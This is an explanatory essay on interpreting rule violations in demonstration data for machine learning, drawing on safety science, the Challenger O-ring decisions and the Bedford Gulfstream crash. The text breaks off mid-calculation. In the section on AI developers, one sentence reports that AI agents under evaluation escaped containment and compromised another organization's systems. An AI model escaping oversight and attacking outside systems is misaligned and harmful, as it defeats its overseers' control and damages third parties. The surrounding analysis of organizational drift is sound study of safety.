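# Telling tolerated risk apart from accidents and normalized deviance in demonstration data

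## Three ways to explain a broken rule in expert data

Engineers often teach a machine a skill by giving it demonstration data, which are records of people who already have that skill. A driving system gets hours of human driving, and a language model gets text that people wrote. The people in these records count as experts, but they still break rules, as when drivers speed or pilots skip checks. A recorded action that breaks a limit, whatever its cause, is a violation. How a learning system should treat a violation depends on why the expert broke the rule, and the record usually leaves that out.

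A car may slow to about five miles an hour at a stop sign's line and then speed up again, although the law requires a full stop. Reporters for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections. Roughly 24% came to a full stop, nearly 71% rolled through and 5.5% did not stop at all. *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of drivers in Los Angeles, measured these "California rolls" and proposed building such data into self-driving cars, partly to avoid rear-end collisions.

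Suppose the driver looked both ways, saw an empty road and judged a few saved seconds worth the small danger. This is a tolerated risk, a violation the expert knowingly chose because the gain seemed worth it. A learner should infer how much danger the driver accepted to save how much time, and under what conditions. The violation is still illegal, and the company that builds the car may not accept the same trade, but the recording is good evidence of the driver's judgment.

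Now suppose the driver was looking for a house number and never saw the sign. This is a mistake, meaning a violation the expert did not intend or would take back. The learner should still learn to stop, so it should discard the recording or give it little weight. If most other drivers saw the sign, their recordings will outweigh this one.

Or suppose that hardly anyone in town has stopped at that sign for years. No crash followed, and rolling through it became the way people drive there. That is normalized deviance, a violation that a group has gradually come to treat as normal because nothing bad came of it. More data will not help here, because every driver in the sample has the same habit and averaging over them only measures that habit more precisely. The learner should go back to the rule and the danger it is meant to prevent, and not count the habit's popularity as evidence of safety.

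All of these drivers leave the same speed trace.

### What a learner does with the recording

The simplest method is behavior cloning, which trains the system to produce the expert's action in each situation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes its known weakness, which is that a small prediction error takes the system off the expert's path and further errors follow. Broken rules pose a different problem. Behavior cloning has no way to represent why an expert broke a rule, so in effect it treats every violation as something worth doing. If 71 drivers in 100 roll through a stop, a faithful copy does so about 71 times in 100, and it reproduces the distracted drivers along with the careful ones.

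Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from the behavior to the goals that would make it sensible. A rolled stop then becomes evidence that the driver values time above a full halt. The inferred goals can carry over to roads that nobody recorded, which a table of copied actions cannot do. But the method has to assume something about how well people pursue their goals, and a driver who missed the sign can end up with a preference for missing signs. (There is a proof that behavior alone cannot separate preference from error.)

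A third approach keeps the goal and the limit apart. Liu and colleagues set it out as a constrained decision problem. Without a term they add to reward variety in the system's choices, it reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\epsilon$$

Here π is the policy, the system's way of picking an action. The reward r scores action a in situation s at step t, the cost c measures the number or severity of violations, and γ, a number below one, makes later steps count for less. 𝔼 is the average over many runs. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost within a budget, ε. The constraint is hard when ε is the lowest achievable cost, usually zero. When ε is larger, the constraint is soft, and some runs may exceed the budget if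 others stay below it.

The three explanations of the rolled stop imply different budgets. If the driver tolerated the risk, the budget was above zero, and the recorded violations are evidence of its size. If the driver made a mistake, the budget was zero or near it, and the recorded violations are noise. With normalized deviance, the group began with one budget and drifted to a larger one, and recordings made late in the drift reflect only the larger one.

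Even a budget of the right size can permit dangerous violations. Massey University's *Stop sign behaviour causes concern* (2018) reports that Andrew Gilbey and Kawtar Tani filmed more than 2,000 approaches to a stop sign. They found that 83% of drivers failed to stop when there was no conflicting traffic, compared with 32% when a car was coming the other way. If each missed stop counts as one unit and the budget is set at the overall average, a policy could meet that budget by stopping on empty roads and rolling through in front of traffic. Preventing this requires a cost or a reward that reflects the danger.

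Constraint inference works out from demonstrations what the expert treats as off limits. In the survey's running example, a simulated agent on a grid finds a shorter path than the expert's. Since the expert never took it, the learner marks the unused squares as forbidden. Under the usual assumption that experts obey the true constraints, a single rolled stop shows that rolling is allowed. Liu and colleagues add that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Most constraint inference algorithms avoid this ambiguity by taking the reward as known.

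### The vocabulary of safety science

Accident investigators have classified broken rules for decades, using finer categories than machine learning does. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason (2008) starts with what the person intended. He calls an error a slip or a lapse if the plan was sound but the person didn't carry it out as intended, as when a doctor writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 or a nurse gives a dose late. He reserves the word "mistake" for a wrong plan carried out as intended, as when a physician uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose. Slips, lapses and Reason's mistakes are all mistakes in the wider sense of the stop-sign example, because the person would take them back.

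Violations are different because the person means to break the rule, though not to cause harm. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, draws the same line. Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a companion chapter, has several kinds:

- Routine violations are habits of least effort, like the muddy track across a park where the architect laid a longer path.
- Situational violations arise where the job is hard or impossible to do within the rules. British railway shunters had to stay out from between wagons until they stopped, but some couplings would only reach at the moment when the buffers met and compressed.
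- Exceptional violations belong to rare or novel conditions. A worker trained to stay out of a gas-filled pit jumps in after a colleague.

Reason also describes violations committed for thrills, which are common in driving. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from the Irish regulator HSA, gives speeding as an example of a routine violation and the airliner landing on the Hudson River as an example of an exceptional one. The exceptional class therefore includes both the fatal jump into the pit and a celebrated rescue, so a label from the taxonomy is not enough to decide what a learner should copy.

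In most situational violations, a person weighs a risk and decides to tolerate it. Reason describes a balance sheet that sets the immediate benefits of saving time and finishing the job against injury, damage or punishment, which seem remote. Routine violations are harder to classify, because a driver who once weighed the danger may have stopped doing so years ago.

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) offers a model of why a whole workplace would move in that direction. In the model, workers can do a task in many ways within a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. They keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Management pushes them away from economic failure and they drift away from heavy workloads, so the small changes add up to a steady migration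 toward the safety limit. Safety campaigns push back, but only while someone keeps them going.

The migration can go unnoticed because hazardous systems have several layers of defense, and a breach of one has no visible effect while the others hold. How far one person can safely go also depends on how well other people maintain their own layers. A driver who rolls through a stop sign may be safe only because cross-traffic keeps to its speed limit, and a system that copies the roll on another road may meet cross-traffic that doesn't.

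Rasmussen did not blame workers for this. In his account, people practically never follow instructions to the letter, and operators' violations look quite rational given their workload and time limits. If he is right, a violation alone doesn't show that an operator was reckless or careless. The date of a recording also matters, because the same crew may have kept a wider margin five years earlier.

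Rasmussen's model covers the pressures, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied what the violations come to mean to the people inside the organization. She coined "normalization of deviance" in her work on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) quotes her definition of it as "the gradual process through which unacceptable practice or standards become acceptable". As the practice is repeated without catastrophe, it becomes the organization's norm. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan recounts that she set out to study misconduct but found that actions outsiders called rule violations after the accident had conformed to the agency's own rules, and that insiders had seen nothing deviant in them. Members of such a group may therefore honestly tell an investigator that they have no violations to report.

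### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations differ in what else should be true when an expert breaks a rule, so recordings may help tell them apart. If they differed only in what people were thinking, no recording could. The predictions below follow from the definitions, and safety research supports some rows better than others.

| Evidence | Tolerated risk | Mistake | Normalized deviance |
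|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Common where the gain is large and the danger looks small; rare when danger is plain | Common where attention, visibility or knowledge fails, whatever the gain | Common wherever the task is routine; responds weakly to danger |
| Trend over time | Level, unless gains or dangers change | Level, or falling with practice and better design | Creeps upward while conditions stay the same |
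| Spread across people | Varies with skill, stakes and taste for risk | Hits many people occasionally, often at the same trap | Covers most of one group, and may be absent from another with the same job |
| Correction afterwards | None; the person can give a reason | Quick after a slip; slow or absent after a wrong belief | None; the question itself causes surprise |
| Reaction of colleagues | They recognize the trade and may dispute it | They point it out or help to fix it | They say nothing, and newcomers learn it as the way to do the job |

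The context row is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors can cluster in certain places just as deliberate violations do. Reason cites British studies of trains passing signals at danger, which found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases. He takes this as evidence of signals that were hard to see or badly placed, more than of error-prone drivers. Likewise, drivers may repeatedly roll through a stop at one corner because a hedge hides the sign.

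Whether a driver corrects is also incomplete evidence of an accident. A driver who brakes hard just past the line has probably slipped, but one who does nothing may also have made a mistake. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, says that planning mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and can go unnoticed for long periods.

NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore-safety regulator, defines a routine violation in *Human factors* as one that most members of a workplace commit. In *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, an interview study of community pharmacies, a dispenser described seeing one person go against a procedure and concluding that it must be all right. Participants mostly went along with what their colleagues did, often because they lacked the time to do otherwise.

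The stop-sign footage from Massey University is consistent with more than one explanation. Drivers stopped 68% of the time when a car was coming and 17% when the road was clear, which looks like people weighing danger. But on the clear road, only 11% stopped when the car ahead had not, against 17% with no car ahead, and that looks like a norm spreading. A car ahead that did stop made no difference. Gilbey took this one-sided imitation as a sign of conscious choice, reasoning that pure mimicry would copy good behavior too. That may be right, but a driver who has just waited behind a stopped car may also feel that the stop is already done. Gilbey's forecast that compliance will worsen is an extrapolation, because the footage contains no trend. Testing it would require filming the same corner again some years later.

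Most training data is in a worse position than this. Reason observes that minor excursions past a safe limit, the kind that flight recorders log automatically, are plentiful but carry very little information about their causes, while rare disasters are documented in detail. Demonstration data consists almost entirely of records of the first kind. He also reports a survey of 182 workers on a North Sea platform in which four factors accounted for 64% of the variation in rule-breaking, while a model based on supervision and punishment accounted for only 20%. The four factors were whether workers expected to break rules, whether they saw an opportunity, how competent they felt and how well the work was planned, and a log of positions and speeds contains none of them.

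### When the rule is at fault

This all assumes that the rule was right and that someone measured it correctly. Reason drops the first assumption and allows for good rules, bad rules and no rules. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in 1988, the emergency procedure sent people to the galley, directly in the fireball's path, and most of those who obeyed died. The divers who went down to the water instead were among the survivors. Bad procedures are common outside emergencies too, and Reason traces nearly 70% of human performance problems in the nuclear industry to them.

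Measurement errors are harder to notice. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a cycling-law site's list of observational studies, notes that one study counted a stop as complete only after two stationary seconds, which is more than the law requires. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations* found that 44.5% of vehicles did not "properly" stop, while about three-quarters in Connecticut failed to make a full stop. Different roads surely explain part of that gap, but different definitions may also contribute. A log that samples speed once a second can also miss a short stop.

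In these cases the learner's cost function is wrong and needs correcting. Penalizing the behavior would teach the system to follow a bad rule, or to avoid false violations reported by a faulty sensor.

A bad rule and normalized deviance look almost the same in the table. In both cases, most of the group breaks the rule, nobody corrects the violation and colleagues say nothing. They differ in whether the danger is real, and establishing that takes evidence from outside the demonstrations, such as crash records or an engineering analysis. A short run of good outcomes is not enough because, as Rasmussen explains, other defenses may be preventing accidents. A violation can also be dangerous even when the rule is unworkable. The shunters had little choice about standing between the wagons, and in the last years of British Rail the buffers crushed an unacceptable number of them every year.

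### Where the explanations overlap

A single violation can fit more than one explanation, and the explanation that fits can change over time. Reason uses the word "misvention" for a deliberate violation based on a mistaken judgment. His example is the Chernobyl operators, who deliberately shut down safety systems without understanding the reactor's physics, so the risk they accepted was different from the one they were actually taking. He also describes how people first break a rule because it is the only way to finish a job, then find that breaking it is easier and make it a habit.

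English and Vincent (2026), in *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?*, describe that path in hospitals under pressure. At first, staff may know that they are falling short of the standard and that patients face more danger. If the pressure continues and no obvious harm appears, the workaround becomes ordinary and the risk becomes, in a sense, invisible. In poorly resourced hospitals, however, many health workers still know that their workarounds endanger patients and carry on with resignation. English and Vincent count this as normalization too. A junior doctor may have to choose between giving unscreened blood to a child with life-threatening anemia and giving none. Giving the blood is a tolerated risk for the doctor, even where years of shortage have made the choice routine for the hospital.

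Sincere belief does not distinguish tolerated risk from normalized deviance either. In the ASA Culture Section's interview *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018), Vaughan describes how a "cultural belief in acceptable risk" was produced at NASA. People who hold such a belief will sincerely say that they weighed the danger and accepted it. Their answer fits the definition of a tolerated risk even though the process that produced it matches normalized deviance.

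It helps to ask why the experts believe that breaking the rule is acceptable. A town's drivers might roll through a junction because engineers measured the sight lines, counted the crashes and found a full stop unnecessary, or because the drivers have always done it and haven't crashed yet. A learner would need the engineers' records, or proof that none exist, to tell the two cases apart.

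## The Challenger O-rings: how damage came to count as acceptable risk

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known since 1977 that the joint did not behave as its designers intended. NASA documented the danger, and people who have studied its engineering records still disagree about why the agency accepted it.

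Each booster was a stack of steel segments packed with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, each a quarter inch thick, sealed every joint between segments (a "field joint"), and other rings sealed the nozzle. The primary ring had to hold back the gas, the secondary ring was its backup, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat. Neither the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986), so the original limit on erosion was zero.

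### From the first warning to the first waiver

In September 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The metal on either side of the joint should have bent together and squeezed the rings, but it bent apart by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol saw no serious problem, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote in October that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Memos he drafted in 1978 and 1979 warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure, and the Commission found no reply to them.

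*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's own history of Marshall, gives the managers' side. By their account, motors had repeatedly fired on the ground without leaking, and Thiokol knew more about solid rockets than Marshall did. The engineers who objected wanted a new joint on later hardware, the managers said, but stopped short of asking NASA not to fly.

The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a primary ring eroded 0.053 inches deep. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a recovered field joint, yet Marshall left it out of the top-level review for the next flight. Tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint opened under pressure. On 17 December 1982 they reclassified the joint from "Criticality 1R", where the R stands for redundant, to "Criticality 1", meaning that one failure could destroy the vehicle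 and kill its crew.

NASA required a backup in such a system, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a headquarters official, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other NASA managers told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection.

### Vaughan's cycle

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan found that these decisions repeatedly followed the same sequence. A signal of danger appeared and was officially acknowledged, engineers reviewed the evidence, the risk was officially accepted, and the shuttle flew. The Commission's records show three rounds of this sequence in 1984 and 1985, each named here after the flight that prompted it. Lawrence Mulloy managed the booster project at Marshall.

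| Step | Flight 41-B, February 1984 | Flight 51-C, January 1985 | Flight 51-B, April 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger signal | About 0.05 inches of erosion on a field-joint ring | Soot past primary rings; first heat damage to a secondary ring | A nozzle's primary ring eroded 0.171 inches and never sealed; its secondary eroded 0.032 |
| Acknowledgment | Thiokol filed a problem report | Mulloy demanded a history of all erosion | Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint" |
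| Review | Calculated maximum of 0.090 inches; a test ring sealed with 0.095 inches missing | Thiokol found that cold made leakage past the ring more likely | Engineers blamed a weak leak check and raised its pressure |
| Acceptance | Headquarters agreed to fly "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" | Headquarters heard that the risk was acceptable | Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row |
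| Next launch | 6 April 1984 | 12 April 1985 | 29 July 1985 |

The reviews contained real engineering, but the 1984 calculation assumed that the ring would seal. Mulloy later explained that 0.090 inches was the most a ring could lose under that assumption, and the ring on 51-B never sealed. By then Thiokol had lowered its predicted maximum to 0.070 inches. The ring on 51-B lost 0.171 inches, more than twice that, and the Commission found no mention of the discrepancy in the next top-level review.

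Vaughan's *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing Challenger with the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, explains why such signals did not alarm engineers. Some were mixed, because a flight without damage followed one with damage and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others looked weak because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Thiokol, for instance, described the cold before 51-C as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Once erosion became frequent, engineers took it as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

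A safety check caused some of the damage. Crews forced gas between the rings to confirm that they would seal. At higher pressures, this blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the primary ring in flight. As the test pressure on the nozzle joint rose from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew the test had this effect but kept the higher pressure because a test at lower pressure could miss a bad ring.

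### A limit that moves with the last flight

An example with invented numbers shows how far the cycle can shift a standard. Suppose the design allows no erosion, reviewers accept up to 0.02 inches more than their reference point, and a ring fails at 0.10 inches, a limit nobody knows yet.

| Flight | Erosion (inches) | Limit set from the last accepted flight | Limit set from the design |
|---|---|---|---|
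| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02: accept | 0.02: accept |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04: accept | 0.02: stop |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.06: accept | 0.02: stop |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08: accept | 0.02: stop |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10: accept, although the ring has failed | 0.02: stop |

If $e_n$ is the erosion on flight $n$ and $\delta$ is the allowance, the moving rule is $e_n \le e_{n-1}+\delta$ and the fixed rule is $e_n \le e_0+\delta$. Under the moving rule, erosion can reach $e_0+n\delta$, which grows without limit as flights continue, even though every reviewer applies the same allowance.

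O-ring erosion measured 0.053 inches in 1981, about the same in early 1984, and far more on a nozzle in 1985. The accepted limit rose from zero to a calculated 0.090 inches, and later flights continued even after a primary ring had failed to seal. Commissioner Robert Hotz suggested to Mulloy that the criteria for flight had loosened as experience of erosion increased. Mulloy agreed, at least for the failed primary seal.

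The safety margin also depended on which erosion figures were compared. Mulloy told the Commission that the margin was about two and a half, because a test ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing and the worst field-joint erosion was 0.053 inches. His questioner replied that the flight reviews had originally compared possible erosion of 0.090 inches with a tested 0.095, a margin of roughly 5%.

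A fixed limit may be stricter than it needs to be, and engineers should be able to relax it when they learn more. But they need evidence other than flights that happened to return safely. Commissioner Richard Feynman called NASA's reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette". If every launch had carried a 3% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened about half the time ($0.97^{24}\approx 0.48$).

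### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that thirty-four people at three sites joined a telephone conference that evening. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber O-rings would be too stiff to stay in contact with the joint as it opened. They had tested this in 1985 by squeezing a ring between metal plates, then drawing the plates apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

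Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. That was the temperature of flight 51-C, the coldest so far and the one with the worst soot, so even the cautious side based its limit on a flight that had already been accepted. Mulloy rejected the reasoning. His Marshall colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

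Thiokol's people then left the call for about half an hour. According to the engineer Roger Boisjoly's testimony to the Commission, a senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. The joint temperature the next morning was 31°F.

The participants had flight data on temperature, but the managers compared only the flights with damaged rings. Those flights launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage to field-joint rings, compared with three of the nineteen inspected flights at 66°F or above. A twentieth flight in the warmer group couldn't be inspected because its boosters sank. The University of Waterloo uses the case to teach what can happen when people judge a trend from part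 of the data.

Raising the pressure of the leak check does not explain why field-joint damage was more common on cold flights, although the numbers are small. All four cold flights came after crews raised the pressure on the field joints in early 1984, but so did eleven warm ones. The Commission's list of flights shows damage to field-joint rings on all four cold flights and on two of those eleven warm ones. Nozzle rings also had damage on many warm flights, which may be part of why Mulloy said he could find no correlation with temperature.

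Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, went back to the 23 earlier flights with usable data. They fitted a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta T$$

where $p$ is the chance of ring damage at temperature $T$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers estimated from the flights. A negative $\beta$ means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls, and they found strong evidence of such an effect. They then estimated the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F as at least 13%. Waiting for 60°F would have brought the figure down to about 2%.

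The 13% estimate is less certain than the direction of the effect, because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch and the estimate depends on the curve holding where there are no data. Still, the data needed for the comparison existed before the launch. A system that learns only from logged violations would repeat the managers' error, because finding out when violations become more likely also requires the uneventful cases.

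### Overruled engineers or obedient managers

Much of the testimony to the Commission supports the familiar account of that night, in which managers under schedule pressure overrode their engineers. Boisjoly said that no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching, and that Thiokol had to prove the launch unsafe, whereas it normally had to prove a launch safe. Lund agreed that the roles had switched. Investigators also quoted Mulloy's remark that NASA would not be able to launch until April.

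Vaughan started from this account but abandoned it. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she says the Commission had not understood the language NASA's managers used. At the hearings, for example, the chairman, William Rogers, had trouble seeing how a manager could impose a launch constraint and then waive it for every flight. To Mulloy, a constraint was a problem that each flight review had to address before launch, and the waivers were part of that procedure. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, gives her conclusion as "no rules were broken" and adds that nobody gambled with lives they understood to be at risk.

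Vaughan's best evidence is her observation that NASA always halted flights to fix problems it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. Managers willing to trade lives for schedule would presumably have flown with the cracked duct too. Boisjoly, who fought the launch harder than almost anyone, told the Commission that managers had the right to hear an engineer out and then decide.

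But the claim that "no rules were broken" is too strong. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the shuttle program office in Houston, and the Commission found that the 1985 constraint was never reported there. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights, and five came back with heat effects or erosion on a nozzle O-ring. In December 1985, the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell requested formal closure of the erosion problem while his team was still looking for a fix. He told Rogers that he did so "because I was asked to do it."

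In the familiar account, schedule pressure led managers to gamble that night, while in Vaughan's it had influenced ordinary trade-offs between cost, schedule and safety for years, until flying with erosion seemed normal. Her account better explains why the erosion was accepted repeatedly over such a long time. The reversed burden of proof on the last evening is harder to explain as routine, because both Boisjoly and Lund described it as a departure from how reviews usually went.

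### What a learner would make of the files

Suppose a system learned to make launch decisions from NASA's flight reviews for 1984 and 1985. It would repeatedly find a known defect, a written analysis, a stated margin and an approval, followed by a safe return. Thiokol's recorded resolution after the cold flight of January 1985 was "accept risk". With no other evidence, the system would reasonably conclude that these experts knowingly tolerated a risk. It might infer an erosion limit of 0.09 inches from the 1984 reviews and a looser limit from the late 1985 reviews.

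Colleagues also disputed the risk openly, as one would expect if it was tolerated rather than normalized. People in a group that has normalized a deviation are supposed to find nothing odd in it, yet Boisjoly warned in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened an October report with "HELP!" A learner trained on headquarters records would see little of this dispute, though. After 51-C, an 18-page briefing that discussed temperature shrank to a single page that left it out.

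However, many of the people who approved the flights misjudged the risk. Marshall and Thiokol kept relying on the secondary ring for years after NASA had formally stopped counting it as a backup, so part of what looks like acceptance of risk was a mistaken belief that the ring would seal if the primary one failed. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the two senior officials above Marshall in the launch decision, did not know about the 1985 constraint or its waivers, so they could not have knowingly accepted the risk.

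Normalized deviance, with some mistaken beliefs mixed in, probably best explains why NASA accepted O-ring damage in 1984 and 1985. The strongest sign is that the damage came before the limit that permitted it. A learner could notice this only if its data included the original expectation of no erosion, the date of each later limit, and the test results that arrived in between. It could then treat the approvals as evidence of what NASA had come to accept, and estimate the danger from the tests and the full flight history.

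### The comparison with AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that companies building advanced AI are prone to the same drift. They draw four mechanisms from Challenger, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organizational structures that keep safety information from decision makers, and weakening independent oversight. They then look for each mechanism at AI developers.

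The historical half rests on official investigations of all three disasters and a review of 33 studies, which found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Some facts about AI companies are also on record. Safety researchers have resigned publicly, saying their employers put products first. Developers write and enforce the safety policies meant to restrain them. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another organization's systems.

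The claim that these facts show normalized deviance rests on analogy. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has shifted onto those who urge caution, just as it did at NASA. They cite mostly theoretical and strategic writing about AI races for this, whereas the evidence on Challenger includes sworn testimony from people who were in the meeting. They concede that "consistency is not proof" and that the resignations and revised policies would also fit organizations learning under difficult conditions. They call their contribution conceptual rather than empirical.

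Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases cannot show how often a relaxed standard leads to disaster, because all three organizations ended in disaster. The sample leaves out any organization that loosened a rule and turned out to be right. The managers' comparison of damaged flights has a similar weakness.

AI developers also lack a counterpart to the original limit of zero erosion. Barkett and colleagues argue that without a mature standard, industry practice becomes the baseline. They propose tracking how the companies' published safety policies change. If the companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information. If they are normalizing deviance, the wording should grow more permissive in step with competitors' moves. The first published version could serve as the fixed reference point. The results will be hard to interpret when a rival's release and new safety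 findings arrive in the same month.

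## Recorded flights: skipped control checks and unstable approaches

Flight recorder data resembles demonstration data much more closely than NASA's launch reviews do. It shows what skilled pilots did with the controls on flight after flight, but not why. Investigators have had to interpret two such records of broken rules, one from a single business jet and one from airlines around the world, and reached quite different views of the rules themselves.

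### The control checks at Bedford

On the night of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people aboard. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock on. This lock protects a parked airplane from wind damage by holding still the elevators, which raise or lower the nose, the ailerons, which bank the wings, and the rudder. The crew skipped two steps in the manufacturer's checklists, which call for releasing the lock when starting the engines and then moving all three controls from stop to stop to confirm that they are free.

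The jet's quick access recorder stored flight data on a memory card. According to *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the card held data from 176 takeoffs going back to 31 August 2013, ending with the attempt at Bedford. The same two pilots flew every time. Before the 175 earlier takeoffs, they made two complete control checks and 16 partial ones, which covered one or two of the three controls. They made no check before the other 157.

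AVweb's *Hanscom G-IV Crash* described a preliminary report that the recorder showed no movement consistent with a control check before the accident takeoff. On that evidence alone, the crew might have forgotten the check. The NTSB cites research showing that even highly skilled experts commonly leave out a step. By spring 2015, investigators had released the count of control checks on earlier flights, although AIN's *NTSB Docket on Bedford Accident Details Crew Actions* (2015) still reported no explanation for the crash. The final report, in September, called the omission "intentional, habitual noncompliance".

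"Habitual" follows from the count, because pilots who normally do a check and sometimes forget it would miss it on a few flights in 175, and these pilots failed to complete it on 173. "Intentional" is harder to support. Both pilots had died and neither had recently flown with anyone else, so the NTSB concedes that it had little hard evidence about their motives. A pilot who wrote a case study of the crash on the website Code7700 concludes of the crew's reasons, "We will never know." The NTSB argued that two people who leave out the same step nearly every time probably share a view about whether it is needed. In its account, they had probably decided at some point to skip the check, and skipping it then became their accepted practice. The NTSB could not establish whether they consciously skipped it that night, so the intention it describes may be a decision from years earlier.

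The NTSB calls this process "procedural drift", and it closely resembles normalized deviance. Pilots who repeat a check for years without finding anything may come to regard it as unimportant. On all 175 earlier takeoffs, the elevators began to move at 60 to 80 knots, so the lock was off each time. The crew had therefore made 157 takeoffs without the check and never met the danger it guards against. Like the shuttle's safe returns, that is weak evidence of safety, because a crew with a 1% chance of leaving the lock on each flight would still have about a one in five chance of making 157 flights without doing so ($0.99^{157}\approx 0.21$).

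The crew had released the lock before every earlier takeoff, so leaving it on at Bedford was probably a lapse rather than a habit. The crash thus combined a mistake with a normalized violation, skipping the control check that would have caught the mistake. Even a partial check would probably have been enough, because the lock holds all three controls.

Another defense had also failed, without anyone knowing. With the lock on, a mechanical stop was supposed to limit the throttle levers to about 6 degrees of movement, too little for the airplane to gain significant speed. Tests on nine other Gulfstream IVs found that the levers moved three to four times as far. The Federal Aviation Administration had approved the design from engineering drawings, without a functional test. Rasmussen's drift model describes this hazard, in which people give up one layer of defense while trusting the others.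 Even a pilot who had thought carefully about skipping the check would have underestimated the risk if they had counted on the stop.

The two pilots also had few colleagues who might have objected. They flew together for 84.5% of the airplane's hours in 2013 and all of its hours in 2014. One of them was the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing the procedures. Large airlines keep pairing pilots with new colleagues, which makes it harder for two pilots to sustain a habit of their own. A contract pilot who had flown with the junior pilot two or three times, several years before the crash, remembered a complete control check before each flight. That suggests the pilots' checks had become less thorough over time, although people may also be more careful in front of a stranger.

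The company's paperwork showed none of this. An outside auditor wrote in 2012 that "Best practices are consistently employed in all facets of the program" but had not observed a flight. Both pilots passed recurrent training in September 2013, where skipping the check would not have been acceptable. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, concluded that they knew the requirement and behaved differently when someone was evaluating them. A system trained on their simulator sessions would have learned to perform the check, even though the pilots skipped it on real flights.

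### Testing the record for a trend

If normalized deviance explains the skipped checks, they should become more common over time, whereas accidental skips at a constant rate should be spread evenly through the record. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the takeoff number of each of the 18 checks. Splitting the 175 takeoffs into five equal blocks gives the following results.

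| Takeoffs | Takeoffs with any check | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–35 | 10 | 29% |
| 36–70 | 2 | 6% |
| 71–105 | 1 | 3% |
| 106–140 | 3 | 9% |
| 141–175 | 2 | 6% |

The checks are most concentrated at the very beginning. Eight of them, including both complete ones, came in the first 14 takeoffs. If the chance of a check never changed, the 18 checks should be spread like cards in a shuffled deck, with an average of 1.4 in the first 14 places. The chance of finding eight or more there is

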